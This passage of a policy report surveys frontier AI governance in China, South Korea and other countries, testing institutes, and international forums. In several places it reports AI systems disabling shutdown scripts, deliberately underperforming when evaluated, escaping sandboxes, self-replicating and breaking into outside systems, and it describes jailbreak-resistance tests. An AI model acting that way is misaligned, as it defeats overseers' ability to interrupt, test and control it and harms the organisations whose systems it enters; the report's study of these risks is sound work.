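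The CAC and six other agencies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Public chatbots normally meet this condition.

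The developer tests the model itself or pays another organisation to do so. It then submits its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check these and test the model themselves before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. A company that builds a service on someone else's approved model usually needs only a simpler registration.

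TC260 set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The table shows the main checks in the 2024 version.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
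| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check includes questions on China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

The questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The 2024 document also tells providers to pay attention to models that could deceive humans or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

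A chatbot that explained how to culture a dangerous pathogen might fail a question about terrorism, but the developer doesn't have to find out whether the explanation would help a novice. The tests also don't measure whether the model can break into a network or would try to escape its developer's control. The 90% pass mark would be far too low for these dangers, since it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

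The filing duty depends on public use, whereas the EU and the American states use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. A modest shopping chatbot may have to go through the review, while a company can use a much more capable model internally without filing. The review also does not control what people abroad do with downloaded weights.

China has added checks for AI companions, which imitate a friend or partner. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must also issue a reminder to anyone who uses the service for two hours without a break. The rules ban virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the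 newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a broader account of AI risks every September since 2024. In the first version, it wrote that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

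In Version 2.0, TC260 also warned that terrorists might use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer report that one of its proposed countermeasures was to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. This would prevent a model from repeating a protocol from its training data, but it is a weak defence if the model can search the internet or work out the missing steps from ordinary biology. Removing the data would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

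TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control partly as a present problem. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that humans may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of progress.

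On cyber risk, TC260 distinguishes attackers who use AI from agents that attack a system on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The second case resembles the Hugging Face breach, and California's SB 53 would also count it as a catastrophic risk if it did enough damage. TC260's framework includes an appendix on risk management for agents.

In the framework, TC260 also calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks. Chinese officials could therefore cite the document in trade disputes as well as in discussions of runaway AI agents.

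The framework isn't binding, but regulators can judge companies against it, said Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Ignoring it would be risky for a company, especially since TC260 also writes the standards for the filing tests. Sheehan and Singer think the framework may preview future standards and regulations.

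### The Cybersecurity Law, agents and liability

Since January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI. The article supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring and oversight, but it creates no new duties for developers and doesn't address the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a publication from Beijing-based Concordia AI. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* treats the article as more significant because it gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific rules later.

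In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines say developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, The Straits Times reports. They are more practical than the framework's warnings, but guidelines rank below formal regulations in Chinese law. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agent safety, which describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

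Courts may put more direct pressure on developers. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI, a victim of generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as a system becomes more autonomous. That duty gives companies a reason to restrain their agents, although a lawsuit can begin only after the damage is done.

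China still has no general AI law. Caixin (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up work on one. The legislature had put AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published a draft. Scholars have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

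### Frontier-risk tests by Chinese institutes

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published one of the broadest Chinese evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It used two limits for each risk: a "yellow line", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a "red line", beyond which it is too dangerous to develop or deploy further.

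No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. The cyberattack result is now badly out of date because models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

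Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University had reached a more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two open-weight models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model made a working separate copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. But the models already had access to their own weights and a suitable machine, and nobody tried to stop them. The experiment shows that they could copy themselves, which is only one part of escaping human control.

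A major state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models in 2025 and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. It set that priority before the escapes of summer 2026, which TC260 took into account in its third framework.

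Concordia AI runs the most regular public comparison of models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards over time, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

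These studies show that China has researchers who can test for catastrophic risks. But no rule requires developers to wait for their results, and the CAC publishes the names of approved services without their test scores. Some of the most worrying evidence comes from developers. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax disclosed that its new model, M4, could break some published encryption schemes, escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and offers them only to selected Chinese research institutions, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

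### Two readings of China's record

On the more hopeful reading, China could control frontier AI quickly if its leaders decided to. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. China also already requires a review before release, so the CAC could add tests for hacking or biological weapons by changing a standard, without waiting for the legislature.

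China's leaders have reasons to do so. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose statements that support its case. State Security Minister Chen Yixin gave a more specific reason in September, when he warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. If that threat worries Beijing, a Chinese model with similar capabilities that anyone can download should worry it too.

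The less hopeful reading is that China built its system to control content and keep society stable, and that catastrophic risk remains a subject for advisory documents. Recent enforcement supports this view. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to rules on labelling AI-generated content and on particular sectors. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July was aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. And when American AI leaders called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

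The second reading describes the binding rules better. The first is a plausible forecast, but it assumes that speed would favour stricter control. Chinese agencies have also used their freedom to relax rules. They softened both the generative AI measures and the companion rules between the draft and final versions. A review for frontier risks would also need testers who can probe a model for weeks, and the CAC has not shown publicly that it has them.

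Beijing's treatment of open-weight models will probably show which reading is right. These models have helped Chinese companies compete abroad, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach after more restricted American models proved less useful. But TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

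China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. For now, companies make many release decisions themselves. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, but it can change that policy at any time.

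## Testing institutes in other countries and the network that links them

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia have set up AI safety institutes since 2024. Most are small research bodies, and none can order a developer to hand over a model. South Korea comes closest to combining testing with enforcement, because its AI Basic Act covers the institute and puts safety duties on developers. All of these countries except India belong to an international network whose members compare testing methods.

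### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The South Korean government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers the institute in Article 12, according to the list of articles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described South Korea as the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI. The claim holds only if it excludes the EU and California, which are not countries but already had such rules in force.

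Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce the risks of a covered AI system throughout its life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results of this work to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet before these duties apply:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it
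- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

The compute threshold matches those of California and New York and is ten times the EU's. Because a system must meet every condition, the ministry can't apply Article 32 to a model trained with less compute, even if there is evidence that the model is dangerous. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would therefore fall outside the article, as they do outside the American state laws.

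In early 2026 no South Korean model had reached the threshold, so the duties applied mainly to American companies. A large foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative, which gives the ministry someone within its jurisdiction to deal with. A company counts as large if, for example, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year or has a million daily users in South Korea, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

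The minister can investigate whether companies have carried out their safety duties and submitted the results, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, and can order them to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026) lists refusing an inspection and defying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would first receive an order and would be fined only if it ignored it. The order is probably a greater threat than the fine, since a company that openly defied the ministry could find it hard to sell to South Korean banks or public agencies.

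The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. Until it ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, officials will generally not investigate or fine anyone unless a case involves serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

The institute wrote the ministry's guideline on the safety duties, so its technical staff influence what companies have to do. But Article 32 doesn't require developers to give the institute their models. If a company's report to the minister described weak tests as thorough, the institute could point this out, but it would need the company's cooperation to repeat the tests on a closed model.

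### The dispute over detailed rules

In summer 2026 the ministry consulted on a binding notice that would fill in the details of Article 32. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked it to wait because an expert group that the ministry had set up in March was already reviewing the Act. The association expected the group to consider whether compute was still a suitable threshold. It was concerned that if the ministry went ahead, companies might build procedures for rules that the government would soon replace.

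The association also objected to how the draft treats companies that modify someone else's model. The draft counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, except any that did not materially improve performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, so the second company would take on all the duties if the system also met the other two conditions. The original developer would have none, although it knows far more about how the model was built.

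The association wants the second company to be responsible only for risks that its own changes create. That would be fairer to the company, but it would leave nobody responsible for assessing the dangers in the original model. The ministry could fix this by requiring the original developer to share its test results with companies that retrain its models.

Under the draft, a company would have 24 hours to report an accident after learning of it. It would have seven days from that report to describe its immediate response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat. California normally allows 15 days for the first report. The association called the deadlines too short and warned that staff might write reports when they should be containing the accident.

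It had a stronger complaint about the definition of an accident, which includes actual harm to fundamental rights. South Korea's constitution protects rights such as privacy, reputation and property, so a company might not know whether a false statement by a chatbot counts as an accident. One advantage of the broad definition is that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might be reportable in South Korea as a violation of property or privacy even if nobody was injured, which is much less certain in California.

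Some legislators want to go beyond the compute threshold. A bill introduced on 3 August would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. The government's plans are more cautious. In November the presidential council on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for defence and national security, where it will consider separate legislation because the Basic Act doesn't cover these fields, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

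### Institutes in the other six countries

| Country | Where the institute sits | Founding decision | Who could act on a bad test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Government, 2024 | The government can investigate and advise, but not fine |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government, 2024 | No regulator for frontier models |
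| Canada | The federal innovation department | Government, 2024 | No regulator for frontier models |
| France | Several public bodies, coordinated by the government | Government, 2025 | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| India | A group of universities and research institutions | Government, 2025 | No regulator for frontier models |
| Australia | The federal industry department | Government, 2025 | A new regulator, if parliament creates one |

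Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance, but companies face no penalty for ignoring that guidance. In December 2025 the government said it would double the staff of Japan's institute and eventually expand it to about 200 people, close to the size of its British counterpart.

Singapore built its institute on an existing university centre that had received S$50 million in public money. The institute has done more than most on joint testing, and it argues for testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. A customer service agent, for example, combines a model with a company's database and permission to issue refunds, so it can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss.

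Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, which is less than the American centre receives. A broader AI bill before parliament lapsed in January 2025. If the institute found a serious danger in a model, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it would have no AI regulator to turn to.

France's institute, INESIA, brings together existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It has no legal identity of its own. Unlike in Canada, a regulator could act on the institute's results. INESIA's findings could help the European Commission open a case, though the Commission would still have to establish the facts itself.

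India's institute distributes work among research institutions and concentrates on safety problems relevant to Indian languages and society. It focuses less on frontier risks than the British institute does.

Australia's system may change the most. The government gave its institute A$29.9 million but no enforcement powers. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, the government announced plans for a law that would require incident reports and independent evaluation of frontier models. ZDNet Korea reports that the law would also create a dedicated regulator and apply to frontier developers that want to do business in Australia. The government has not decided which models to cover or when the duties would begin. If it lets the institute carry out the compulsory evaluations, testing and enforcement could be more closely linked in Australia than in South Korea.

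There is little public evidence that these institutes regularly test closed frontier models before release. For most of them, the best-documented tests are those they ran together.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States became its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The members chose three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

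The network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became its coordinator. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as part of a wider trend. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, since a network for measurement sounds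 less like a step towards regulation.

The change was partly substantive. Members now concentrate on how to test AI well and leave each government to decide how much risk is acceptable. This narrower task is easier to agree on, because a country that wants strict rules and one that wants none can both use a reliable test.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, get a model's best performance, keep logs and make results comparable.

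Test results from different institutes may not be comparable, because a headline score can leave out details of how the test was run. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30% of independent attempts. An institute that allows one attempt would report a 30% chance of success, while one that allows five and counts any success would report about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Two governments could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous because their testers allowed different numbers of attempts.

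### A joint test in ten languages

In early 2025, Singapore's institute led the network's second joint test, which examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. A language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also checked the answers.

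Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, particularly against jailbreaks. A developer that tests its refusals only in English may therefore overestimate how well they protect people who use other languages. The measurements also had a problem, because the automated judge agreed with human reviewers more closely in some languages than in others.

Such errors can reverse a comparison. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in English and 12% in Telugu. If the judge recognises 95% of the unsafe English answers but only 75% of the Telugu ones, and makes no other mistakes, it will report rates of 9.5% and 9%. The model would appear safer in Telugu although it was safer in English. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the automated judge and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

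The exercise provided little evidence about catastrophic risk because neither model was at the frontier and the prompts tested safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. It was useful because it showed that countries can't simply translate a test and compare the scores.

A third exercise later in 2025 tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants used public benchmarks and concentrated on how to run the tests, because methods for testing agents were still new. The network planned to write further guidance on agents after the Seoul meeting.

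### What membership does not provide

The network is not based on a treaty. Members can leave, decline to join a test or keep their findings to themselves, and membership gives an institute no right to examine a developer's model. A small institute that wants to test an unreleased OpenAI model must make its own arrangements with OpenAI.

In September 2026, the White House interrupted Britain's access to new American models. Britain was the network's coordinator, but the network had no rule it could invoke to protect that access.

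Secrecy would limit cooperation even between members on good terms. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain openly what they tested and how, but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks or test questions on chemical weapons. Governments could share those details privately, but a country that receives only the public version can't repeat the most important tests and has to trust the institute that ran them.

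The United States is still a member of the network but has a smaller role than it had at the start. It helped Britain and Singapore run a pilot test in 2024, while the network's reports on the two exercises in 2025 list participants only from the other nine members. The United States still influences the network through technical standards. The network's guide builds on a NIST document about evaluation, and NIST published the members' earlier agreement on automated tests in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

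China does not belong to the network. Members can still download and test Chinese open-weight models, but not the full version of MiniMax's M4, which the company offers only to selected Chinese research institutions.

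## Forums and agreements between governments

Governments discuss frontier AI at the UN, at a series of AI summits, in the G7 and, since September 2026, in talks between the United States and China. These discussions have so far produced declarations, summaries and a system in which companies report on themselves. Outside the EU, no agreement between states requires anyone to test a dangerous model or keep it off the market. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, but it mainly covers human rights and does not oblige states to apply it to national security.

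| Forum | Who takes part | Main output | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus companies and other groups | Co-chairs' summary | Nobody |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations; company commitments | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments; companies that volunteer | Code of conduct; company reports | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Council members and other signatories | Treaty on AI and human rights | States that ratify it, once it is in force |
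| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Founding agreement | Members, but no known rules for developers |
| US-China talks | The two governments | Planned channel for incident warnings | Nobody |

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel in the same resolution. At the Dialogue, governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year to compare experience and discuss cooperation. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects the resolution lists; others include human rights and open-source software. The Dialogue's mandate, like the panel's, excludes military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

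The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

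Participants disagreed about priorities before they arrived. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is understandable, since a government without reliable electricity or data centres has more immediate problems than losing control of an AI agent.

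The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' order of priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Loss of control and AI-enabled weapons are not among them. According to IISD, Guterres had named "red lines", limits that nobody may cross, as one of his four priorities at the meeting. Civil society groups had also asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary, including a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

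A more practical idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Deadlines and definitions for incident reports differ between, for example, South Korea, New York and California. A common form would save companies work and let governments compare cases. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the approach cannot bind the United States or China.

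The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Such a text would not be law either, but governments would find it harder to ignore than a summary because they would have negotiated it. A third session would require the General Assembly to renew the Dialogue's mandate.

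### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on the dangers of frontier models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The agenda of the Seoul summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety.

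France renamed its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and widened it to subjects such as jobs, investment and the environment. Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech there to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, Britain partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on access and development. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" there but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

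Catastrophic risk thus went from a main subject of the summits to a minor one while the evidence for it was growing. The week of the New Delhi summit included a session on Bengio's safety report, but as one subject among many. Switzerland plans to host the next summit, the first since AI agents broke into outside companies, in Geneva in 2027.

The most specific safety promises came from the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

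By METR's count, 12 companies had published such frameworks by the end of 2025. Z.ai and MiniMax were not on METR's list. Nobody could penalise the companies that missed the deadline, and each company that met it chose its own thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, but it could therefore release the model without breaking its promise if it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

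The commitments still made it normal for frontier developers to have a safety framework, so California, New York and the drafters of the EU's code of practice could more easily ask for one later.

### The G7 and the OECD's reporting system

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. In October that year, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 points include testing models before and after release, protecting them against theft and reporting misuse.

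The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting system for the code in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how the company identifies and manages risks, secures its models, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, and funds safety research. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies.

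The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. If a company writes that outside experts test every major model, a reader cannot learn from the system how long the experts had or what they found. The reports are more useful for comparison. If four developers describe how they protect model weights and a fifth answers vaguely, a customer or journalist can ask why.

The G7 updated the system in May 2026 to draw on more data sources, and officials are encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for incidents. But Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian in June. The leaders had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch at the summit, and their main commitments on AI concerned children's safety.

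### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. A signature does not make a treaty binding. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Fewer than five had done so by the end of 2025.

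States that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply directly to public authorities. A state may either apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks through other suitable measures, so it has considerable freedom in how strictly it regulates frontier developers.

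The exceptions matter more for catastrophic risk. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The drafters were not writing about AI agents escaping during tests, though a lawyer could argue that an agent's break-in interferes with privacy. The treaty provides no inspectors or fines, even for a clear violation. States report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their record and make recommendations.

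### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. The members aim to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". China ratified the agreement in November 2026, a step towards bringing it into force, but WAICO has no publicly known power to inspect a model or sanction a member.

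Chinese leaders present WAICO as a response to poorer countries that want a share of the technology. Guterres attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Tanner and colleagues record that experts at a Brookings discussion said WAICO had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments, and described it as more of an exercise in optics. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models.

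The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by summer 2026. It deals with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, and its declaration is not binding. Some of the Brookings participants feared that the two groupings would split the world into an American and a Chinese camp. But Kazakhstan has joined both, so membership of one does not yet rule out the other. Neither grouping has published safety rules for frontier models.

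### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the Chinese side included the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The most significant result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the overall outcomes modest.

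The US and China resumed talks on AI under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The US kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Within days they agreed to set up a communication channel and to meet again in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

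Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November round was still due, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

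If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began copying itself onto servers in China, a quick call could give Chinese engineers time to contain the agent and could reassure their government that the country was not under attack. But the caller would have to admit to a failure and might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Each government would also have to hear about the incident from its own developers first, and in the United States, reporting to the White House is voluntary.

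Trust is low as well. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead. The dialogue is attached to trade negotiations, which gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the safety talks.

### Arguments over global rules

The best argument for international rules is that a country that acts alone may put itself at a disadvantage. If the EU requires expensive safeguards and other countries do not, developers can move their work or delay their European launches. A shared minimum standard would reduce that disadvantage. In Geneva, the EU warned of such a race to the bottom. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies compete, also went to the UN in September to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

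A second argument is that it would be unfair for people outside the countries developing frontier AI to share the consequences of a serious accident without having had a say in the precautions. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Geneva session, observed that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). At the General Assembly in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about them (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)).

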